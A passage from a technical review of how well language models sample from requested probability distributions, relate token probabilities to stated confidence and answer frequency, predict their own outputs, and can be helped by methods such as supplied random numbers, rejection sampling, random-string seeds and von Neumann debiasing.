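*Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could identify a distribution from a situation. (This is Jia Gu, not the Xiangming Gu who led *The Illusion of Stochasticity*.) For example, it told models that an average of three babies were born per hour and asked for the number of births in each of 100 future hours. When also asked what kind of distribution the numbers followed, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were right more than 80% of the time, but their numbers usually failed a goodness-of-fit test. GPT-4 never passed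 in three of the five situations, and its best pass rate was 40%. These rates are rough because the study used a test designed for continuous values on counts and dice rolls.

A model can also show that it knows a distribution by recognizing it in data. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used Python to generate sets of 100 zeros and ones, with the probability of a one ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each set had come from a given distribution. The model was good at rejecting the wrong distributions, which required more than copying a percentage. When the model judged sets made from its own draws, it often rejected the distribution it had been trying to follow, because the draws contained too many ones.

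The prompt for those draws gave only the probability of a one. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes cut Llama's average distance to the target from 0.25 to 0.12, but the best wording differed between models. Xiao and colleagues also developed a remedy, a form of rejection sampling that relies on the model's ability to judge samples.

### Whether token probabilities follow the request

A list can have the right proportions even if the model gave each value a probability near 1 just before writing it. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking eight models for long lists of numbers and recording the token distribution before each number. One target distribution gave 70% to the number 2 and 10% each to 1, 3 and 4. The other was nearly even, with 20% for the number 4 and 10% for each of the other digits from 1 to 9.

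The researchers divided the models into two groups. In "D-models" (deterministic models), one number usually had a probability above 0.9 at each step, even when the target distribution was nearly uniform. These were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek V3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. "E-models" (exploratory models) had flatter token distributions that followed the target more closely. These were Mistral Small, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

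The published distances use a different scale, so the table converts them to total variation distance.

| Target and group | Average distance at each step | Distance of the finished list |
|---|---|---|
| 70% target, D-models | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 70% target, E-models | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Nearly even target, D-models | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Nearly even target, E-models | 0.43 | 0.14 |

On the nearly even target, the D-models' lists were slightly closer to the requested proportions than the E-models' lists, although the D-models' token distributions were much further from the target at each step. The sampler had little influence on what the D-models wrote, so their lists resemble the written-out counts that Jang and colleagues found. The sampler had more influence on the E-models' lists, but their token distributions were still more concentrated than the target.

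The researchers tested whether D-models keep their lists balanced by raising the probability of numbers they have used too little. They found almost no correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability, and suggest that D-models follow an overall plan instead. They did not test that idea, and a weak correlation does not rule out more complicated ways of keeping count.

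A model may not stay in the same group when each draw comes from a separate call. GPT-4o counts as an E-model here, but it collapsed to a single answer when Jang and colleagues asked for one draw per call from a 70/30 split. In a separate call, the model can't see its earlier numbers as it can when writing a long list.

### Why describing is easier

A description has one correct answer, apart from differences in format. To write "A: 70%, B: 30%", a model only needs to give the right token the highest logit at each step. The exact size of its lead over the other tokens hardly matters, though a larger lead makes mistakes less likely. This is why GPT-4o could describe the targets even at temperature 0.

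A draw has no single correct answer, so the model has to give each option the right probability. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between two options requires a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats. A gap of 3 nats would produce the more likely option about 95% of the time. The large gaps that often follow post-training therefore make draws less accurate, even though they make descriptions more reliable.

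A correct explanation of a distribution followed by one plausible number is poor evidence that a model can draw from that distribution, because a single reply can't show how the model's draws are distributed. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 random processes, some of which the models had to work out from a program or a story. With two draws per task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed a lenient goodness-of-fit test on 98% of tasks. With 100 draws, they passed on only 15% and 5%, respectively.

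### What it means to know a distribution

In these experiments, a model "knows" a distribution if it can describe or recognize it when asked. That ability does not show that the network represents the same distribution internally while making a draw and then fails to use it. When GPT-4o draws from a 70/30 split, it might only work out which option is more likely, as the test with swapped percentages suggested.

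Reasoning text doesn't settle the question either. In the April 2026 study by Gu and colleagues, models described the target correctly in their reasoning and then failed to draw from it. Abaskohi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning often included a wide range of numbers, but the model kept giving the same one as its answer. They conclude that the model has more knowledge than its answers show. But a model can produce a wider range of numbers in its reasoning without giving them the right probabilities. For DeepSeek V3.2, the numbers in the reasoning matched the targets less well than the final answers did.

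Some of the missing knowledge may be visible in the token distribution. Meister and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's distance from the human results from 0.550 to 0.273, close to the distance of 0.229 when it described the distribution. GPT-4's logits therefore contained useful information about opinions, but the differences between the logits were too large. For Llama 3 70B, the adjustment made little difference.

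*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a similar case in which a small model answered yes to every question. The gap between its logits for yes and no was usually larger when yes was correct, and moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%. The output probabilities already contained the information, so there was no need to look for it deeper in the network.

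Looking for an internal representation would require other methods, such as the one in *D-Models and E-Models*, which converts the network's intermediate states into token probabilities. In most of the models tested, these probabilities were fairly even in the early layers and became sharply concentrated near the output. They then moved towards the target in E-models but stayed concentrated in D-models. These results give no sign that D-models compute the right probabilities and later lose them, but the method can miss information stored in another form.

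Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used probes to find correct answers inside Llama 3.1 8B that the model did not give. A similar probe could look for the requested percentages while a model makes a draw. Finding them would not prove that they affect the answer. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) explains that testing for an effect requires changing the internal states and checking whether the output changes. None of the studies comparing descriptions with draws did this.

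## Stated confidence, token probabilities and answer frequencies

Unlike a request for a random number, a factual question has a right answer, and a model can output a probability that its own answer is right, called its stated confidence. Researchers can compare stated confidence with the token probability of the answer and with the share of calls asking the same question that return that answer.

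Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model reasons before it answers. In one call, it answers Canberra and says it is 90% confident. Its token distribution gave "Canberra" a probability of 99% when it wrote the word. Over many calls, it answers Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney the rest.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How likely the model says the answer is to be right | 90% |
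| Token probability | How likely the answer's tokens were, given the text so far | 99% |
| Answer frequency | How often separate calls give this answer | 70% |

The model can give its final word a probability of about 99% in every call and still answer Canberra in only 70% of calls. That probability depends on the reasoning in the one call, as in the set-up of *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), and in the other 30% of calls the reasoning may lead to Sydney.

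When a model answers without reasoning first, an answer's token probability in one call should match its frequency over many calls, provided that both refer to the same temperature and that each answer has only one wording. Either condition can fail in practice. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and other common software typically report probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the sampler used. If the software reports 70% and 30% for two answers while the sampler runs at 0.5, the first answer appears in 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, of calls. A model may also write "Canberra" in some calls and "It's Canberra" in others, so neither wording's probability equals the share of replies that name the city.

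Stated confidence has a different standard, which is accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Stated confidence, token probability and answer frequency can all agree even if the model is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that had learned the wrong capital of Australia could answer Sydney in every call, with a token probability near 1 and a stated confidence of 100%, and be wrong every time.

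Answer frequency does limit accuracy. Only one city is the capital, so the model in the example is right in at most 70% of calls. If it states 90% every time, including when it answers Sydney, it is overconfident on this question by at least 20 points. If it states 90% with Canberra and 10% with Sydney, its confidence doesn't contradict its answer frequencies, because the evidence for Canberra can be strong even though the model sometimes reasons incorrectly.

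### Where the stated number comes from

A model might derive its stated confidence directly from its own token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly using the company's Gemma 3 27B model and general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answered each question, then received a second prompt containing the question and its answer. It then chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing any reasoning.

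Token probabilities explained little of the variation in these labels. When the model gave its answer and its confidence in the same run, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. For the labels from the second prompt, it explained 8.4%. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including those of the first token and the least likely token, together explained 10.0%. For comparison, the labels from the two runs correlated at 0.63, so either set explained about 40% of the variance in the other.

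The researchers also examined activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Activations at the line break just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance, beyond what the six summaries explained together. In the second prompt, that line break comes before the request for a confidence label, so the network had already computed something relevant before the request. Copying these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying activations one token later had no such effect, and neither did changing them just before the answer, where the network produces the probabilities for the answer's first token.

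Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The copying experiment supports this better than the variance figures do. Activations contain thousands of numbers, while the six summaries cover only the wording the model chose, not the competing answers, so the 10% figure may understate how much information about confidence the token distributions hold.

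Gemma's token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71, so a separate evaluation is not necessarily a better one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The copying results also held, with some differences, for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, but the variance figures above are only for Gemma on TriviaQA.

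### The dispute over which signal is better

Researchers have disagreed for years about which measure of a model's confidence to trust. Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), found that agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), recount this history and show that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them.

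They read each answer's token probability after two different texts: the bare question, and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label stayed the same. They did this for 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest was Qwen3.5-9B.

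| Average over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Calibration error here means the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. The average calibration error hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In a typical combination, the gap between the two signals changed by 0.287, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. The two signals swapped places on calibration in 8 of the 20 combinations. They also swapped places on AUROC in 8, counting only swaps too large to attribute to chance.

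The mean token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The first figure was usually below the model's accuracy and the second was always above it, so which was closer to it depended on how hard the questions were. Most of the change came from the instruction. Just asking for a short guess moved the average AUROC in favour of the token probabilities. An answer's token probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the prompt.

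Stated confidence also depended on wording, though it is meant to measure whether an answer is correct. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer under its standard name instead of another accepted one, the models' confidence rose by 0.114. Confidence in a correct answer was only 0.056 higher than in a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it was lower.

### The same few round numbers

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the 101 values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models at temperature 0 for an answer and a confidence score on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

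| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Share of top three values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

Repeating the same confidence values resembles favouring certain values in random picks, but it is not a fault in itself, because a model should state the same confidence for equally easy questions. These models were overconfident, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated 95.

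Tests with different scales suggest that a preference for certain numbers is part of the cause. The models still favoured round numbers on odd scales such as 0 to 73, and when the scale ran from 60 to 100 they stayed near the top instead of spreading out. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100, raising GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79 on a measure where 1 means that stated confidence uses all the information available in the task.

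When stated confidences bunch at a few values, users have less control over how many doubtful answers they discard. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify short film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. To exceed 98%, a user had to discard 39.7%, because the model had stated no confidence value that would allow a cutoff in between.

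A model's stated confidence, like its other text, comes from a probability distribution over tokens. Merdjanovska and colleagues used this distribution to average the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability. If the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.8 and 8 with a probability of 0.2, and the units digit is 5, the result is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 5 = 93. This produced hundreds of different values, and discarding 28.1% of the film reviews was then enough for 98% accuracy. The logits therefore contained usable information that the stated figure left out.

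Bunching also distorts comparisons between methods. The researchers ranked five ways of estimating confidence. One was the share of four calls that agreed on an answer, which can take very few values. That method ranked first when the researchers drew straight lines between the available cut-offs on a graph of accuracy, and last when they used steps. Steps are fairer because straight lines give a method credit for cut-offs that nobody could use.

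### Forecasting their own answers

A model could also try to predict how often it will give each answer, which differs from describing the distribution in a prompt. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and the model's token distribution gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A correct forecast of its own draws would therefore be 67.8% heads, not the 0.5% in the prompt.

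In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing such forecasts directly. They asked 20 open models to summarize all the answers they might give to a factual question and how likely each was. To score a summary, they hid one word of a new answer and had a second model predict it, once given the summary and once given 50 real answers. A good summary leads to the same predictions as the real answers.

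Summaries written in one go did not reliably have lower error than a single plain answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, the error was 0.091 for the plain answer, 0.094 for a summary and 0.096 for a summary after reasoning. It fell to 0.084 when the model first saw 20 of its own sampled answers, and this step reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models. The models could therefore summarize a spread of answers they were shown, but they couldn't produce one unaided. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned first, it often listed several possibilities for questions that it answered the same way every time.

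Training can improve self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common result. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

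Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behavior using anything beyond its training examples. They trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B and compared it with a Llama trained to predict itself. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The main tests used temperature 0, where a model has one answer to predict, but the paper also reports that models trained to predict themselves gave better-calibrated forecasts of their answers at temperature 1. Self-prediction failed on longer outputs such as stories.

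Tests without special training have had mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that a model's answers about language matched its own token probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. But in *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

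One of their tasks used ethical dilemmas with two options. The researchers averaged a model's probabilities for the options over ten runs with reasoning, then asked it to forecast that average without reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to the average than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues consider this definitive evidence of self-knowledge, but their measure, the KL divergence, heavily penalizes extreme probabilities. If the true figure is 70%, an immediate answer of 99% scores 0.78, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.08. Asking for a forecast might have improved the score simply by making the model more cautious.

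An accurate self-report can also come from knowledge of models in general rather than self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' reports with their measured behaviour on traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. The self-reports scored 0.04 on average, while predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models scored 0.53. Showing models records of their own past behaviour raised their score only to 0.19.

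The spread of a model's answers is at least partly predictable before the model writes any of them. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (November 2026) trained separate programs to forecast the internal representations of a model's answers over repeated calls, using activations from before the first answer token. Qwen2.5's activations forecast these representations for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 nearly as well as those models' own activations did. Much of the predictability must therefore come from the question, so a model that forecast its own answers this way would have little advantage over an outside observer.

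### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is harder to report because the network has no direct access to it and can only infer it from the text. For *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 in late 2024 to estimate its temperature. The model usually denied having one. When told in the prompt that it did, it correctly guessed "relatively low" in an example at 0.5. At 1.5, it gave a garbled denial.

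In another version, the model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged its own sampling temperature from the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct judgement as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They offer their examples as illustrations and give no success rate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make the same inference. They compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and announces a fever. Their definition requires introspection to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation.

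In a repeat of the test in June 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote different kinds of sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and judged whether the temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second test, the models judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. They did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

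Someone who has both the text and the logits can estimate the temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives the best estimate as the temperature at which the chosen tokens' logits add up to their expected total. This method would be imprecise for a single short sentence, which has few tokens, and judging whether the sentence sounds crazy would be much less reliable.

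### When a mismatch is an error

A token probability applies to wording, so it need not match a model's stated confidence that a claim is true. A model can reasonably state 99% confidence in a fact that it could phrase in five equally natural ways, even though each phrasing may have a probability of 20%. Conversely, a model that has just written "The capital is Can" will give the rest of "Canberra" a probability near 1, whether or not the sentence is true.

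Stated confidence is wrong when it doesn't match accuracy, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings of 100. When a token probability differs from how often the model gives that answer, the comparison is usually faulty. For example, the two figures may come from different temperatures or prompts, or only one may include the effect of the model's reasoning.

These standards coincide for random picks. No number from 1 to 100 is the correct one, so a stated probability can't be checked against a correct answer. If GPT-4o's output states that each number has a 1% chance of being its answer, that is a claim about its own draws, and it is false because GPT-4o answers 42 in 78% of them. The statement that a uniform distribution gives each number 1% is true regardless of what GPT-4o draws.

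## Ways to make the draws match the request

When a model's draws don't match a requested 70/30 split, the model may have misinterpreted the request, failed to turn randomness into a choice, or had no usable randomness. Each remedy supplies part of what a draw needs and leaves the rest to the model, so comparing remedies helps separate these causes.

### Supplying the random number

In an April 2026 study, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked for a draw based on it. In one example, the number was about 0.6394, and Qwen3-32B had to pick one of seven colours: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink or black. The model split the interval into seven equal parts, one per colour, and found the part that contained the number. It then checked the result by multiplying 0.6394 by 7, which gives about 4.48. Rounding down gives 4, which is purple when red is counted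 as 0. For an uneven split, the parts have different sizes, so in a 70/30 choice between A and B, any number below 0.7 means A.

A bell curve takes more work, because the model has to treat the supplied number as a share of the curve and find the value with that share below it. In another example, the supplied number was 0.025 and the curve had a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so Qwen3-32B answered −24.96.

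Gu and colleagues ran goodness-of-fit tests on six sizes of Qwen3, counting a p-value above 0.05 as a pass.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Digits 0–9, p-value | Bell curve, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | below 0.01 | about 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

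The four identical values for digits suggest that these models all converted the same supplied numbers correctly, so the test was measuring the numbers. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which had failed every test when they had to draw unaided, therefore understood the request and could do the arithmetic but lacked the random number.

This also explains why the algorithm in one of Jang and colleagues' ten prompts barely helped GPT-4o. The model had to generate the random number itself, and that number was already biased.

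Gu and colleagues also had models work through a pseudorandom generator by hand. Such a generator starts from a number called a seed and repeats the same arithmetic, each time on the previous result. A toy version might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16, so a seed of 1 would lead to 8, then 11, then 10. The researchers gave models the code for a real generator and a different seed in each call, with no way to run the code. Qwen3-1.7B produced the correct digit in 21% of calls, Qwen3-4B in 93%, Qwen3-8B in 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94%. Models struggled with bell curves, which required a second random number and the multiplication of two very large numbers. When the models had to choose their own seeds, they chose some more often than others, which made the results biased again.

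A program can also supply randomness by shuffling the options before each call, which requires no arithmetic from the model. A model that always picks the third option will then pick every option equally often. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested shuffling combined with 50 rewordings of the prompt on DeepSeek-R1. This worked well when the target probabilities were equal and worse when they were unequal, as expected, because shuffling treats all the options alike. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the wording in their simulated surveys, which cut GPT-4o's error by 21%, much less than asking for a description did.

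### Letting the model run code

Many chat assistants can write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the company's servers. The program draws from an ordinary random number generator, and the model only has to report the result.

When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python sandbox, the models called the standard function for random integers and usually set no seed. That is normally fine, because Python takes a fresh seed from the operating system. But in this sandbox the draws became deterministic, probably because the environment set the same seed at the start of each run. Each call started a new run and drew one number, so every call returned the first number of the same sequence, whereas a thousand numbers drawn in a single run would have looked random.

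Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time removed the bias in Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding line and remained biased. Even with that line, calls that run at almost the same moment can get related seeds. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its place in the sequence between calls. Python's SystemRandom generator is another option, since it takes its randomness from the operating system and ignores any seed.

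### Accepting or rejecting a supplied flip

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. Xiao and colleagues wrote it as a prompt, which they call verbalized rejection sampling:

1. A program flips a fair coin.
2. The prompt tells the model the target distribution, the result of the flip, and that the flip came from a fair coin.
3. The model reasons about the case and answers T to accept the flip or F to reject it.
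4. An accepted flip becomes the draw. After a rejection, the program flips again.

The model should accept a result x with probability

P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P(x) is the target probability, Q(x) is the fair coin's probability, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) for any result. Suppose the target is 70% heads. M is then 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept heads with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1 and tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43. Out of 1,000 flips, it would keep all 500 heads and about 214 tails, and 500 out of 714 is 70%.

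Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets, from 0% to 100%, with 100 draws per target. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.196 when the model drew directly and 0.060 with rejection sampling. Even perfect draws would average about 0.031 at this sample size. Rejection sampling also reduced the distance for GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, in most cases by more than half.

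This method's success is surprising because the model still has to accept tails at random 43% of the time. Xiao and colleagues explain that the model's bias now affects the draws less. One of the two results always has an acceptance probability of 1, which the models handled well, so the bias affects only the other. If the model accepted tails 63% of the time instead of 43%, the draws would be 61% heads instead of 70%, so a 20-point error in the decision would become a 9-point error in the result. The guaranteed advantage over direct draws shrinks as the target moves away from 50/50.

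The researchers also checked whether the wording alone could explain the gain. They removed the outside randomness by fixing the proposed flip at the same value in every call, and the average distance was 0.117. But the models were usually leaving M out of their calculation. When the prompt made them include it, the distance rose to 0.183, close to that of direct draws. The full procedure, with real flips, still had a distance of 0.073 after the same correction. Most of the dependable gain therefore comes from the procedure and its supplied flips.

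Verbalized rejection sampling reduces the need for the model's own randomness but does not remove it. If the target is a fair coin, M is 1 and the model should accept everything, so its output is the program's flip. If the target is 70% heads, the model should accept every heads but only some tails. A model that always made the same decision about tails would produce 50% heads if it accepted them all, or 100% if it rejected them all.

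### Random strings written by the model

Sampling can still provide a model with randomness. When the distribution over answers has collapsed, sampling the answer directly adds almost no randomness, but generating a long string of characters involves many more random draws, each from a less one-sided distribution.

Misaki and Akiba's String Seed of Thought is a prompt that tells a model to write a random string and then manipulate it to make the draw. The model chooses the method, and one common choice was to add the characters' numerical codes and take a remainder. For the string k7Qz, the codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, so if remainders from 0 to 6 mean A, the draw is A. For uneven targets, the models often multiplied each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so that the order of the characters also affected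 the result.

Adding up the codes of several characters can cancel out their biases. Suppose that each character's code is even 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that an even total means heads. With n characters, the chance of heads is ½ + ½ × 0.4ⁿ. One character gives 70%, two give 58% and eight give 50.03%. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version of this result.

The tests covered five models, with 100 draws at a time. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon divergences from the target distribution, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. On the 30/70 coin, a model that always gave the more likely side would score 117.

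| Model | 30/70 coin, plain prompt | 30/70 coin, string | Nine uneven options, plain prompt | Nine uneven options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 290 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 111 | 4 | 297 | 45 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 | 138 | 18 |
| Random-number generator | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

GPT-4o's draws went from total collapse to a fairly good match, and two of the reasoning models came close to a real generator. All of these models are from 2024 or 2025. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often couldn't do the arithmetic. The method can also fail when a model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character of a string that usually starts the same way.

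Guo, Lv and colleagues examined the strings in August 2026 (*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*). They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, for 16-character strings from an alphabet of 95 characters. None of the models used the characters evenly, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of them across 1,000 strings. Adding up the characters can cancel this bias, but the calculation assumes that each character is a new random choice. Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with the same eight characters, K7mP9xQ2, and the more of a string a model repeats, the less randomness the calculation can extract from it.

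One remedy has the model write two strings, shuffle the characters in each, and compare them position by position. The model records a 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. Comparing k7Qz with P9xA gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Read as a binary number, 1001 is 9, and dividing by the 16 possible values gives 0.5625, which serves as the random number between 0 and 1. The full method uses 16 positions, for 65,536 possible values.

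The comparison works because, if both characters are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however uneven the distribution is. Only ties bias the result. They always count as 0, so the chance of a 1 is (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the chance of a tie. If a model used 29 characters equally often, this would be 48.3%.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions. The table shows their results for decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured by the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the draws and that of the target. With 200 draws, a perfect generator's gap would exceed 0.096 only 5% of the time.

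| Model | Direct draw | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

Using two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. It also helped when Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions. The model made C the correct answer 64% of the time with a direct prompt, 38% with one string and 25% with two.

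The model's strings remain the weak point. Without the shuffle, Claude Opus 4.6's gap would have been 0.342, worse than with one string, so its two strings were clearly not independent. When a program wrote the strings instead, the gap fell to 0.055. Mistakes in the later steps mattered much less. MiniMax M2.5 got the full comparison right in less than a quarter of its replies, but its errors barely changed its distribution on most targets, because a miscalculated random number can still be random. The errors do undermine the researchers' claim that anyone can audit a draw by following the model's written steps.

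### Making a biased coin fair

A method attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann produces fair flips from a biased coin, even if the bias is unknown. The method is to flip the coin twice and record the first result if the two differ. If they match, both are discarded and the process starts again.

GPT-4o's plain coin flip, which gave 85% heads in Jang and colleagues' test, works as an example. Each pair comes from two separate calls:

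| Pair | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | Discard |
| Heads, tails | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | Heads |
| Tails, heads | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | Tails |
| Tails, tails | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Discard |

The two useful pairs, heads-tails and tails-heads, are equally likely whatever the bias. Together they make up 25.5% of all pairs, so a fair flip takes an average of 1/0.255 ≈ 3.9 pairs, or about 7.8 calls. In general, the average number of calls is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of heads. Fair flips can then produce any other split. A 70/30 split takes two of them on average, or about 16 calls.

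The number of calls this method needs for one fair flip rises quickly as the coin becomes more one-sided. GPT-4o gave one side 97.5% of the time when the prompt explicitly asked for 50/50, so a fair flip would take 41 calls on average. With a logit gap of 14 nats, it would take about 1.2 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side in all 200 calls, so the method would have produced no flips, because it can only remove bias from draws that vary.

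The flips must also be independent, so they can't come from one long response or from stored replies. For example, a model that writes H T H T H T in one response gives three heads–tails pairs, which the method would turn into three heads in a row.

### Training the model to spread its answers

The methods so far work around the probabilities that a model gives its answers. Changing those probabilities through temperature fails, as the token probabilities showed. Searching for a better prompt also has limits. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched automatically for prompts that would produce a chosen token distribution. Distributions with very low or very high entropy were generally easier to reach than those in between. Their targets covered the whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to find a prompt that produces a 70/30 coin flip.

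Training changes the model itself. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, fine-tuned three models from 2023 and 2024 to minimize

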